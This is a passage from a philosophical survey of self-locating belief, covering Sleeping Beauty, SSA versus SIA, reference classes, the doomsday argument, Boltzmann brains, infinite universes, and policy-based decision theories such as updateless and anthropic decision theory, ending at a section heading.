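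She could be in any of three positions: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If each awakening counts as a position, SSA gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and SIA gives them 1/3 each. People who give heads a probability of 1/2 are called *halfers*, and those who give it 1/3 are called *thirders*.

Elga argued for 1/3 in two steps. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, since she can't tell them apart. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. So all three positions are equally probable. David Lewis replied that Beauty should stay at 1/2 when she wakes, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once and so learns nothing new about the coin. But on his view she should give heads 2/3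 when she hears that it is Monday. *Double halfers* say 1/2 both on waking and after learning that it is Monday, so they need an updating rule other than ordinary conditioning.

Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, puts the dispute on a standard list of outcomes, each a pair of a coin result and a day, and states the competing intuitions as conditions on a probability over those pairs:

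- *Indifference*: given which awakenings happen, Beauty is equally likely to be in any of them.
- *Equivalent information*: if Beauty learns that it is Monday, her probability for heads matches that of an outsider who has learned only that she is awake on Monday.
- *The Principal Principle*: before she learns the day, her probability for heads matches the coin's objective chance.

Barlow motivates equivalent information by imagining that the outsider telephones Beauty's room. Once they have talked, both know the same things about the experiment, so it would be odd for them to disagree about the coin. He proves that the three conditions and a mild condition on events of probability zero can all hold only if the number of awakenings is the same however the experiment turns out. Thirders give up the Principal Principle, and halfers give up equivalent information.

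If the experimenters repeat the experiment every week, heads comes up in half the weeks, but only a third of the awakenings happen in those weeks. Both frequencies are correct, so repeating the experiment doesn't settle which one Beauty's belief should match. Bets don't settle it either, because the right stake depends on how she counts the winnings from her other awakenings.

### Who belongs to the reference class

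Suppose the operators also run 1,000 unrelated programs, whichever way the coin lands. If these belong to the reference class, there are 1,001 positions in Heads and 1,003 in Tails. Under SSA, a copy of the original program that doesn't know its server then gives heads

(1/1,001) / (1/1,001 + 3/1,003) ≈ 0.25.

If the other programs don't belong, the answer is 1/2, as before. So a copy's belief about the coin depends on whether a spreadsheet on another machine counts as something it might have been. Under SIA, the answer is 1/4 in both cases.

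The Sleeping Beauty problem shows the same sensitivity. Dogramaci and colleagues add Sunday as a position in each world, so Heads has two positions and Tails has three. SSA then gives heads a probability of 3/7 when she wakes during the experiment and 3/5 on Sunday, before the toss.

A large reference class helps SSA by bringing its answer close enough to 1/2 for practical purposes. With the 1,000 other programs included, a copy that knows it is on server 1 gives heads a probability of about 0.5005. Defenders of SSA sometimes say that real cases are like this. But a large class helps only when the uncertain event affects a small part of it, and some of the most important uncertain events, such as human extinction, would affect most of it.

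Dorr and Arntzenius defend a version of SSA for finite populations that counts equal stretches of observers' lives (*observer-moments*) instead of whole observers. They ask what should count as an observer, which is the reference class question in another form. Some answers are clearly too narrow or too broad. If only five-toed bipeds counted, no evidence could lower someone's confidence that she was a five-toed biped. If rocks counted, the fact that we aren't rocks would be strong evidence that rocks are rare. Dorr and Arntzenius doubt that there is a sharp line between these extremes, and suggest allowing degrees of observerhood or averaging over several definitions.

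Gunter shows that SSA becomes useless for judging theories by one's experience if one avoids choosing a reference class by counting only observers with exactly that experience. Compare a world full of life with an otherwise lifeless one where, by a freak accident, a single brain forms and has the experience I am having now. In both worlds, everyone in my reference class has this experience, so SSA gives it probability 1 in each, and the experience provides no evidence about which world I am in.

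### Doomsday and the presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's incubator example works like the copied program but with bigger numbers. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine also creates one person in each of cells 2 to 100. Under SSA, someone who then learns that she is in cell 1 should lower her probability for heads from 1/2 to 1/101.

If we replace cell numbers with birth order, we get the *doomsday argument*. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, that other evidence makes these equally likely, and that I am the 100 billionth human. SSA gives my birth rank a probability of 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. Learning my birth rank therefore shifts the odds from even to 1,000 to 1 in favor of humanity ending early, without any new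 evidence about wars, diseases or asteroids.

Gunter replies by adopting SIA. Before I consider my birth rank, SIA favours the larger population by 1,000 to 1, and my rank then brings the odds back to even. The two effects cancel exactly whatever the numbers are. Another reply keeps SSA but limits the reference class to people who know that they are number 100 billion, so that the rank can't shift the odds. This reply faces the problem with narrow classes. Dorr and Arntzenius accept the shift in the incubator, where finding oneself in cell 1 does seem to be good evidence that no other cells are in use.

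SIA has a problem case of its own, which Bostrom called the *presumptuous philosopher*. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. As they prepare an experiment to find out which is right, a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Barlow and Gunter both note that if one of the theories implies infinitely many observers, the philosopher becomes certain of it. Dorr and Arntzenius give a version based on a real open question, how easily intelligent life evolves. In a finite but very large universe, SIA would make us confident now that the average galaxy contains many inhabited solar systems, even though we haven't found any life beyond Earth.

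Gunter defends SIA by comparing existing with catching a fish, which is more likely if the lake is full of them. The comparison is reasonable if I might have failed to exist, just as I might have failed to catch anything. The null centre represents that possibility. Under SSA there is no such possibility as long as somebody exists, so nothing corresponds to failing to catch a fish.

### Observers in the same subjective state

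Cosmologists need a rule for dividing a world's probability among the positions in it, because some of their theories imply a universe so large that it contains many observers just like us. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) start by distinguishing *third-person* probabilities, which a theory assigns to complete universes, from *first-person* probabilities for what a particular observer will see. Experiments test first-person probabilities, but a theory doesn't supply them by itself.

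Their unit is the *observer-instant*, an observer at a particular time. Its *subjective state* is everything the observer believes at that time about herself and her surroundings, whether or not it is true. Their *Principle of Self-Locating Indifference* tells her to make predictions as if her observer-instant were a random, equally weighted pick from all those that share her subjective state, in a long list of universes generated with the theory's own probabilities. If S is her state and X is something that may be true of her,

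P(X | S) = Σ P(U) × (number in state S in U for whom X is true) / Σ P(U) × (number in state S in U),

with both sums over the universes U that the theory allows.

In their example, a theory gives universe 1 a probability of 1/3 and universe 2 a probability of 2/3. Universe 1 contains one observer in state S, who is about to have a heart attack. Universe 2 contains two, and one of them is about to have a heart attack. An observer in state S should give herself a probability of

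(1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 0.6.

Each universe's weight is proportional to its probability times the number of observers in it who are in the right state. This gives each position in the copied-program case a probability of 1/4, and it gives the thirders' answer in Sleeping Beauty.

The weighting doesn't extend across theories. Azhar and colleagues reject the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning, and they let people assign probabilities to rival theories without favoring those with larger populations. The probabilities therefore depend on whether a possibility is a universe within a theory or a separate theory. Suppose that the operators followed a fixed rule instead of tossing a coin, and that a copy finds "one server" and "three servers" equally plausible as theories of what the rule is. It then gives each theory 1/2, and on learning that it is on server 1, it raises "one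 server" to 3/4. These probabilities match SSA's, whereas those in the coin case matched SIA's. This approach avoids the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, but a physicist could turn two theories into one by supposing that a chance event at the start of the universe selected between them, and the weighting would then apply.

### The argument from correct predictions

Azhar and colleagues defend indifference by asking how many observers it would lead to the truth. In an example they borrow from the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin, everyone at a conference wears a hat, 80% of the hats are white, and nobody can see their own. If everyone guesses white, 80% are right, compared with about half if everyone guesses at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7% of those who always guessed white will have been right more often than wrong.

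They extend this to measurement with an example in which many observers in the same subjective state measure a quantity with a typical error of 1%. Some assume they are typical and take their readings at face value. Others assume they are atypical in a way that makes their readings 10% too high, and correct for it. The probability that an observer's best estimate falls within 2% of the truth is 0.95 in the first group and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the second.

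This argument assumes that we know which universe is real but not where in it we are. It doesn't establish the weighting by number. If every copy of the program makes the same guess, the coin makes them all right or all wrong, so the expected fraction of correct copies is 1/2 whether they guess heads or tails. Guessing tails does better only if we pool the copies from many runs, because three quarters of them come from runs where the coin landed tails.

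Azhar and colleagues use another argument for the weighting. Suppose that universe 1 contains a million observers in my state, universe 2 contains one, and the theory makes the universes equally likely. The observers in each universe are numbered from 1. If I learned that I was number 1, I should think the universes equally likely, since each contains exactly one number 1. But if I am in universe 1, I am equally likely to have any of its million numbers. So before I learn my number, universe 1 must be a million times as probable as universe 2. The argument is valid, but its first step applies Elga's claim about Monday to another setting, and a halfer who rejected that claim will reject this step too.

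### Whether typicality needs evidence

The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki deny that we may simply assume we are typical. In the passages that Azhar and colleagues quote, Hartle and Srednicki call it a "selection fallacy" to reason as if some process had picked us at random when there is no evidence of one. At first they held that our data establish only that those data occur at least once somewhere. This view has the same problem as the relevance-limiting thesis, because experiments can no longer distinguish between theories when populations are large.

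Later they proposed testing a theory together with a *xerographic distribution*, a set of probabilities for which of the places containing our data is ours. Assuming that we are typical is then one choice of distribution among many, and they wrote that typicality is "no more motivated by observation than atypicality". Azhar and colleagues object that this makes it too easy to save a theory. The background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in a large enough universe some observers will measure 5 degrees by a fluke. Someone free to choose the distribution can place us among those observers, and the theory then predicts 5 degrees.

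Hartle and Srednicki's best-known example concerns Jupiter. One theory implies that intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere far outnumber humans, and another implies that Jupiter has none. It would be absurd to reject the first theory just because it would make humans atypical of intelligent life in the solar system.

Azhar and colleagues agree that it would be absurd, but reply that their principle doesn't require it. A human and a Jovian don't share a subjective state, so nobody needs to be typical of the two groups combined. In their own version, the "Jovians" are people on Earth who carry a gene that nobody can detect. According to theory A, 100 billion people have the gene and 100 million don't. According to theory B, there are only 100 million people, none with the gene. A patient with a rare flu takes a drug that cures carriers and makes everyone else worse, and he gets worse. This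 result had a probability of 1/1,001 under theory A and 1 under theory B, so it strongly favours B.

That seems sensible, but it depends on not weighting the theories themselves by population. Theory A has 1,001 times as many people in the patient's original state. If he had weighted the theories this way, as SIA requires, his bad reaction would only have returned their probabilities to their starting values.

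Dorr and Arntzenius answer the Jovian objection differently. They use a similar case from the physicist Sean Carroll, in which ten trillion intelligent lizards may live near the star Tau Ceti. If the theories with and without lizards both imply quadrillions of observers elsewhere, the lizards make almost no difference. If there is no life elsewhere, they accept that our not being lizards is strong evidence against the lizards. To make this easier to believe, they replace the lizards with humans whose DNA uses more than two kinds of base pair. If a theory implied that such humans outnumber us by 10,000 to 1, discovering that our DNA has only two kinds would surely count against it. They see no important difference between the two cases, unless the lizards' minds are so alien that they hardly count as observers.

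To address the missing random process, Azhar and colleagues describe five clones in identical rooms. Each clone has a creation number, which is its place in the order the clones were made, and a second number assigned by a random device. Everyone agrees that a clone should give each value of the second number a probability of 1/5. The experimenters then repeat the cloning many times and afterwards tell each clone its two numbers, labelled only X and Y. The clones can't work out which sequence came from the random device, however long they compare their records. Azhar and colleagues conclude that a clone should also give each creation number a probability of 1/5.

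### Adlam's case against any fixed answer

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that cases like the creation numbers are different. Suppose I wake up without an alarm and don't know what time it is. Each possible time belongs to a different possible world, because in any one world I wake only once that morning, although this looks like uncertainty about my position. The biological processes that wake me make some times more probable than others, and another person could assign the same probabilities to when I would wake. Adlam calls this *superficial* self-location.

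In *pure* self-location, all the possible positions belong to the same world. Her example is Elga's story of Dr Evil, who receives a credible message that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, and so no longer knows whether he is the original. There are physical facts about the original and the duplicate, but no process placed "him" in one of those positions, so there is no physical probability for his belief to match. An outsider can't share his uncertainty, because an outsider could only ask whether the original is the original.

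A small change to a case can turn pure self-locating uncertainty into ordinary uncertainty. Suppose two copies of a person wake up, one with blue hair and one with green, and neither has looked in a mirror. If every physical fact about them is settled, each is uncertain only about which copy they are. If one of the dyes stings and nobody knows which, the copy with sore eyes is uncertain about an ordinary fact, whether the person with sore eyes has blue hair.

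Adlam claims that reason doesn't fix pure self-locating probabilities, beyond perhaps requiring them to obey the rules of probability. She argues that in practical cases these probabilities only encode a person's goals, and she uses Bertrand's paradox to argue against treating indifference as a principle of reason. She also suspects that our intuitions come from superficial cases, which are nearly the only ones we meet in everyday life.

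In the case of the copied program, Adlam's view keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 but lets a copy divide the probability of tails among the three servers in any way. If a copy then learns that it is on server 1, ordinary conditioning could give heads any probability from 1/2 to 1. Adlam would presumably keep it at 1/2, because she thinks the double halfers are right about Sleeping Beauty.

In the clone case, the random device gives the second number a physical probability and nothing gives the creation number one, so Adlam considers the difference real even though the records look alike. But a clone who has to guess its creation number and wants to be right most often in the long run can do no better than to treat the two alike. Adlam can answer that this policy reflects what the clone wants and isn't a requirement of rationality. On her view, some science also loses its support. If observers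 in a vast universe may divide their probability as they please, an unlikely measurement need not be evidence against a theory on which somebody was bound to get it. Adlam accepts that her view may undermine some reasoning about multiverses.

### Boltzmann brains

Indifference is hardest to accept when most of the observers who share my experience are deluded. In some cosmological theories, the universe goes on expanding forever, cold and nearly empty. Random fluctuations there occasionally assemble a working brain with false memories, called a *Boltzmann brain*, which usually falls apart almost at once. One is extremely unlikely to form in any given region, but if the emptiness lasts long enough, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Azhar and colleagues note that the standard model of cosmology has this result if empty space is perfectly stable.

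Dorr and Arntzenius treat this as a matter of evidence. Almost all Boltzmann brains have chaotic experiences. If these brains are observers, the experience of sitting comfortably with a cup of tea is extremely rare according to a theory with many of them, and much less rare according to a theory without them. Having that experience is therefore strong evidence against the first theory.

Azhar and colleagues can't use that argument, because they compare me only with observers in exactly my state. Most of the Boltzmann brains in my state would see their surroundings dissolve a moment later. Remembering that mine didn't dissolve can't show that I'm not a Boltzmann brain, because if I were one, that memory would be worthless as evidence. So they argue differently. Suppose theory 1 implies that everyone in my state is an ordinary observer, and theory 2 implies that only a tiny fraction q are.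 If the theories have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the possibilities are as follows.

| | I am an ordinary observer | I am a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | p₁ | 0 |
| Theory 2 | q × p₂ | (1 − q) × p₂ |

When q is small enough, theory 2 is almost never true in the cases where I can do science. Azhar and colleagues conclude that there is no point in pursuing theory 2, though they admit they can't show it is false.

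Dogramaci and colleagues consider giving up indifference instead. Under indifference, someone whose evidence supports a universe full of Boltzmann brains must either reject what looks like good science or believe that she is hallucinating, and both options are sceptical. Their alternative, *Center Bias*, gives a deceived position less probability than an undeceived one in the same world, by a discount factor such as 0.1. The usual answers to scepticism give it some support. If I am entitled to trust my senses because I couldn't otherwise inquire into anything, that is a reason to trust myself but not to think that my duplicates are undeceived.

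Discounting deceived positions brings back the problem with future coins. Suppose an undeceived person lives in a green room on Monday and then dies, after which someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, a second undeceived person lives in a green room on Tuesday. If it lands heads, the person on Tuesday is deceived, because they live in a white room under green light. If SSA is biased with a discount factor of 0.1 for deceived positions, the Monday and Tuesday positions get 20/44 and 2/44 in Heads, and 11/44 each in Tails. The person on Monday should then give heads a probability of 20/31, even though the coin has not been tossed yet.

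A biased version of SIA avoids this by moving the lost probability to the null centre. The two Monday positions and the undeceived Tuesday one get 1/4 each, the deceived one gets 1/40, and the null centre in Heads gets 9/40. The person on Monday now gives heads a probability of 1/2.

But both versions fail in a more ordinary case. Someone with her eyes closed knows that the wall in front of her will look red, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is a white wall under trick lighting. While her eyes are closed, she isn't deceived in either case. Once she opens them, the position with trick lighting gets the discount, and under the biased version of SIA her probability for it falls to about 0.1%. She has learned nothing, because she knew what she would see, and she could have predicted the change. Worse, she could open her eyes to become more confident that the lighting is normal.

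A trick of the light may not be the kind of deception that deserves a discount, but Dogramaci and colleagues don't know how to define the kind that does. Counting every false appearance as deception would penalise someone who knowingly shines a red lamp on a white wall. Defining the deceived as those whose rational beliefs are inaccurate would be circular, since the bias against deception is supposed to help determine which beliefs are rational.

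### Infinitely many positions

All of these rules count positions, and a universe may contain infinitely many. Standard probability theory assumes *countable additivity*, which extends Kolmogorov's rule for adding the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events to infinite sequences of such events. Under this assumption, no distribution gives equal probability to each of infinitely many positions c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on.

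Suppose every position has the same probability p. By countable additivity, the total is p + p + p + …. If p is 0, the total is 0. If p is greater than 0, the first k positions total k × p, which exceeds 1 when k is greater than 1/p. The total is never 1, so the positions cannot all have the same probability.

SSA cannot divide an infinite world's probability equally among its positions. SIA can fail even when every world is finite. Suppose that for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, there is a world with 2ᵏ copies and probability 1/2ᵏ. Each world adds 1 to the number T that SIA divides by, so T is infinite. Barlow excludes such cases by assuming that the expected number of observers is finite.

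One repair is to drop countable additivity and require only that the probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events add up, as Dorr and Arntzenius do. Each position can then have probability 0 while infinite sets of positions have positive probabilities. But this doesn't determine what those probabilities are. Suppose an endless plain is covered with black and white houses in a chessboard pattern, with one person living in each. The natural probability of living in a black house is 1/2. Without moving any house, we could list them in the repeating order black, white, white, since we would never run out of either colour. If only the order in the list mattered, the answer would be 1/3. Dorr and Arntzenius conclude that reshuffling the observers can change the probabilities.

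They suggest using the observers' arrangement in space. The probability of living in a black house would be the limit of the fraction of observers who live in black houses, taken over larger and larger spheres around some point. For the chessboard, this limit is 1/2. Gunter makes a similar proposal using the density of observers, and would also compare universes by density instead of by total number, which would stop SIA from making infinite worlds certain. But sometimes there is no limit. If populated and empty rings alternate around a centre, and each has as much area as everything inside it, the overall density swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Comparing densities also requires comparable volumes, and it is unclear how to compare a universe with two dimensions of space to one with three.

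Another idea is to give each position an infinitesimal probability. Infinitely many of these might add up to 1, but Gunter doesn't pursue the idea because the result would depend on exact comparisons between infinite sizes. Unequal probabilities such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1 without new mathematics, but assigning them requires a reason to give some positions more probability than others. One proposal is to favour positions with short descriptions.

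Where a limit exists, there can be more than one reasonable way to take it. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine an endless road with a wall across it. Houses are 100 metres apart west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart east of it. Taking the limit over expanding spheres gives a probability of 100/101 to living in the west. Adding one house on each side at a time gives 1/2. They recommend a weighted average of the simple methods, with more weight on the simpler ones. If these two had equal weight, the answer would be about 0.75.

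Cosmologists call their version of this the *measure problem*. In theories of eternal inflation, new regions of ordinary space keep forming forever, and relativity provides no useful equivalent of the expanding spheres. One simple method counts everything that happens within a given time of a starting surface, then lets the time increase. New regions form so fast that the youngest always dominate the count, and almost all the observers counted are freak brains that form just after a big bang and die from the heat. Azhar and colleagues set the problem aside and expect their principle to apply once somebody solves it.

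Dorr and Arntzenius don't think the problem is a reason to reject infinite universes. If a method implies that nearly all observers are roasting, it gives our evidence a tiny probability, so conditioning on that evidence removes nearly all of the method's influence on the weighted average of methods. Better methods, if there are any, then have the most influence. But simplicity alone can't determine the weights, because a method that counts rocks as observers is also simple.

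## Choosing policies without self-locating probabilities

A copied program that has to act may not need a rule for dividing a world's probability among positions. Its copies all run the same code on the same input, so they do the same thing. Its designer can therefore choose one *policy*, a rule for what the program does after each possible history of observations, and calculate how well that policy does in Heads and in Tails. The probabilities of those two worlds come from the coin, and the calculation doesn't use a probability of being in a particular position.

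### A ticket for every copy

Suppose each copy can pay 1 for a ticket that returns R if the coin landed heads. Refusing always yields 0. If the copies accept, the single copy in Heads gains R − 1, and each of the three copies in Tails loses 1.

If every copy's winnings count separately, the expected result of accepting is

1/2 × (R − 1) + 1/2 × (−3) = (R − 4) / 2,

so the program should accept when R exceeds 4. A lone gambler who gives heads probability p should accept when R exceeds 1/p. The program therefore bets as if heads had probability 1/4, which is SIA's answer.

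But the group's result might count only once, either because the operators honour one ticket per run however many copies ask for it, or because they care about the average result per copy. Accepting is then worth 1/2 × (R − 1) + 1/2 × (−1) = (R − 2) / 2, so the program should accept when R exceeds 2. It now bets as if heads had probability 1/2, which is SSA's answer. When R is 3, one designer's program refuses the ticket and the other's buys it. The designers agree about the coin and the servers and disagree only about how to add up the copies' interests.

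The match still holds when a copy learns where it is. Suppose the operators tell each copy its server number and sell tickets only on server 1. In Tails, one of the three copies then loses 1, which lowers the total by 1 and the average by 1/3.

| What the copy knows | Winnings added | Winnings averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is running | accept above 4, as if 1/4 | accept above 2, as if 1/2 |
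| That it is on server 1 | accept above 2, as if 1/2 | accept above 4/3, as if 3/4 |

The 3/4 is easier to understand as a betting policy than as a belief. It looked strange as a belief because a copy on server 1 could hold it about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet. The averaging program gives a loss less weight when two other copies have lost nothing, and it does this without making any forecast about the coin.

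Reference classes also have a counterpart, since choosing whose welfare to average over replaces choosing which observers I might have been. If the average also includes the results of 1,000 unrelated programs, accepting gains (R − 1)/1,001 in Heads and loses 3/1,003 in Tails. The program should then accept when R exceeds about 3.99, as if heads had probability 0.25. SSA gave the same probability when those programs belonged to the reference class. Armstrong (2011) pointed out this parallel in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*.

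We can't infer a copy's probabilities from its bets alone, because the bets also depend on what the copy thinks its choice affects. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an act causes. *Evidential decision theory* also counts whatever the act is evidence for, such as other copies making the same choice. When the copies' winnings are added together, the two theories combine with the two probabilities as follows.

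| Probability of heads | Counts only its own ticket | Counts every copy's ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | accept above 4 | accept above 10 |
| 1/2 | accept above 2 | accept above 4 |

Two of the four combinations give the best policy, and they start from different probabilities. Conitzer (2017) reports in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that betting arguments mostly favour thirders, but that halfers may be able to resist them by adopting evidential decision theory. He also describes a game by the philosopher Shaw in which the thirder is said to choose wrongly under either decision theory.

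### Dai's updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a general method of this kind, now known as *updateless decision theory*. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks what an AI's decision algorithm S should output when it receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensor data. Dai treats a possible universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine wherever it contains a copy of the agent. The method has three steps:

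1. The designer gives S a list of world-programs and a utility function that says how good each way of running them would be.
2. For each possible output Y, S estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X.
3. S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

For the copied program, the list consists of Heads, which calls S once, and Tails, which calls it three times. S can't carry out the second step by simulating whole universes, so Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates the results, but did not specify how it would work.

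S never conditions on X. If a world never calls S with input X and doesn't otherwise depend on the answer, it adds the same amount to every option and so doesn't affect the choice. In most situations the agent therefore chooses as if it had conditioned. It chooses differently in *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the AI for $100. On tails, it pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. An AI that has conditioned on heads can only lose by paying. But the policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 on average, so Dai's agent pays. According to the wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential decision theorists refuse when the predictor asks, though both would have favoured paying if asked before the toss. People who find it absurd to pay $100 for a reward they know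 they have missed will count this against Dai's theory.

Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time, which causes trouble when copies need to act differently. Suppose one copy sees "1", another sees "2", and they earn a reward only if one answers A and the other B. Each could take either answer, and nothing in its own calculation says which. Dai's later version chooses the whole policy at once, so it can pick "A on 1, B on 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

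EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all E.

Here E is a complete way for the world-programs to run, M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its utility. Every E is uncentred. The agent finds the best policy before looking at any input, then applies it to whatever input arrives. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the resulting attitude as "You're all your copies at once."

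### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong reached similar results from principles about consistent choice. Suppose that each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can pay x for a coupon that returns £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she can work out what she wants her later selves to do. If she adds up their winnings, buying is worth 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2, so they should buy if x is below £2/3. If she averages their winnings, buying is worth 1/2 − x, so they should buy if x is below £1/2.

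Applying Sunday's plan on Monday requires *diachronic consistency*, the principle that an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. This principle doesn't cover Bostrom's incubator, where nobody existed beforehand to make a plan. Armstrong therefore adds *irrelevant outside details*, the principle that agents who face the same choices, with the same probabilities and consequences, should make the same decision however their situations arose. The people in the incubator should then act as if an earlier self had planned for them.

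Under the last principle, *irrelevant inside details*, only the joint decisions that the copies could actually make, and what each copy would get from them, should matter. If identical copies can't choose differently from each other, outcomes in which they do are irrelevant. Causal decision theorists can object that this assumes the link between the copies' choices matters, which they deny. Armstrong replies that one could see the principle as a deal, since every selfish copy would benefit if all of them followed it.

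For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong uses *self-confirming linkings*. A linking is a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly make, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. For example, if two identical agents believe they will choose alike, they will reason from that belief in the same way and so choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, they will still reason in the same way, so the belief will be false. An agent that follows *anthropic decision theory* accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using ordinary probabilities for the worlds. Agents with different goals also need an agreed way to divide the gains, which Armstrong leaves aside. He applies the theory to the doomsday argument and concludes that the argument gives us no reason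 to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities do.

### The absent-minded driver

A plan made in advance can look wrong to the agent who has to carry it out. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a driver leaving a bar. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second takes him home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is because he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

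If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, which yields 1. When he reaches a junction, knowing this plan, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting yields 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so he expects an average of 2 from exiting. He now wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach a junction. But if he concludes that he would exit at any junction, he must be at the first one, where exiting yields 0, the lowest payoff.

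Randomising doesn't remove the problem. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver with this plan reaches the second junction on two trips out of three, so three fifths of his visits to junctions are to the first. Suppose he adopts 3/5 as his probability of being there and reconsiders p for the rest of the trip. The value of p is now

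3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. He wants to exit twice as often as he had planned.

The clash disappears if he keeps the 3/5 probability of being at the first junction but decides only what to do at this junction, assuming that he follows the original plan at the other. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 if he is at the second junction and 2 if he is at the first, because he will then exit at the second with probability 1/3. The expected value of continuing is therefore also 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

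A halfer would instead divide each trip's probability equally among the junctions on it. One trip in three ends at the first exit and the rest pass both junctions, so his probability of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Exiting is then worth 1.33 and continuing is worth 1.67. If he still decides only for this junction, he will want to continue for certain, which again conflicts with his original plan.

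Halfers can avoid it by evaluating whole plans. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a result by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern: if the driver recalculates his halfer beliefs for each plan he considers, every plan is worth the same at the junction as at the bar. The same two pairings worked for the ticket, where a copy could give heads a probability of 1/4 and count only its own ticket, or give heads 1/2 and count all the tickets.

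In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is a paradox, because a driver at one junction can't control what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein find this plausible but not compulsory, since a driver who changes his mind now has reason to expect that he will do the same at an identical junction. Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) represents the trip as a program that calls a subroutine S at each junction with a random input. The average payoff is highest when S exits on a third of its inputs, and S doesn't need to assign a probability to being at the first junction.

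Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far suitable self-locating beliefs can make causal decision theory agree with the policy that is best to choose in advance. They start with *Newcomb's problem*, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. A causal decision theorist normally takes both boxes, since the prediction is already made. But if she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she is a simulation the predictor is running, taking only the closed box is worth 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both.

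Cooper and colleagues prove that self-locating beliefs can support the best policy whenever the rest of the world responds smoothly to changes in the agent's policy. When the response can change abruptly, there are cases in which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always supports the best policy. A designer can still compare policies directly in those cases.

### Copies that care only about themselves

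To score a policy in a world, the agent needs a value for that whole world, and a selfish agent may not have one. Suppose two selfish copies of an agent are in rooms 1 and 2 and know their room numbers. The copy in room 1 can give up 1 so that the other copy gains 10. Whether a policy of doing so is good depends on which copy the agent is.

The method was meant to avoid self-locating probabilities, so it can't defend the policy by saying that both copies would have welcomed it before they learned their room numbers. That defence gives each copy a probability of 1/2 of being in each room, which makes the policy worth 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 10 = 4.5 to each. One could appeal instead to the original agent before the copying. This works if that agent cared equally about both successors and could bind them to the policy, but a selfish copy in room 1 can answer that nobody made such a commitment.

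An AI that can edit its own goals might replace "me" in those goals with fixed weights on its future copies before anyone copies it, because it expects to do better that way. Selfish goals might therefore not last in such an AI, but this doesn't settle how a copy that still has them should act.

Armstrong finds that even the definition of selfishness affects how someone should bet. Suppose a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, either Beauty or her duplicate, Snow White, is created, with equal probability. If it lands tails, both are created. Each person created can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

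| What Beauty cares about | Heads, Beauty exists | Heads, Snow White exists | Tails | Buy below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Whoever exists on heads, herself on tails | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

The two heads cases have probability 1/4 each and tails has probability 1/2, so the value of buying is 1/2 − 3x/4 in the first row and 1/2 − x in the second. Neither version of Beauty cares about Snow White's winnings on tails, yet the first bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept.

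### Wanting to know how the coin landed

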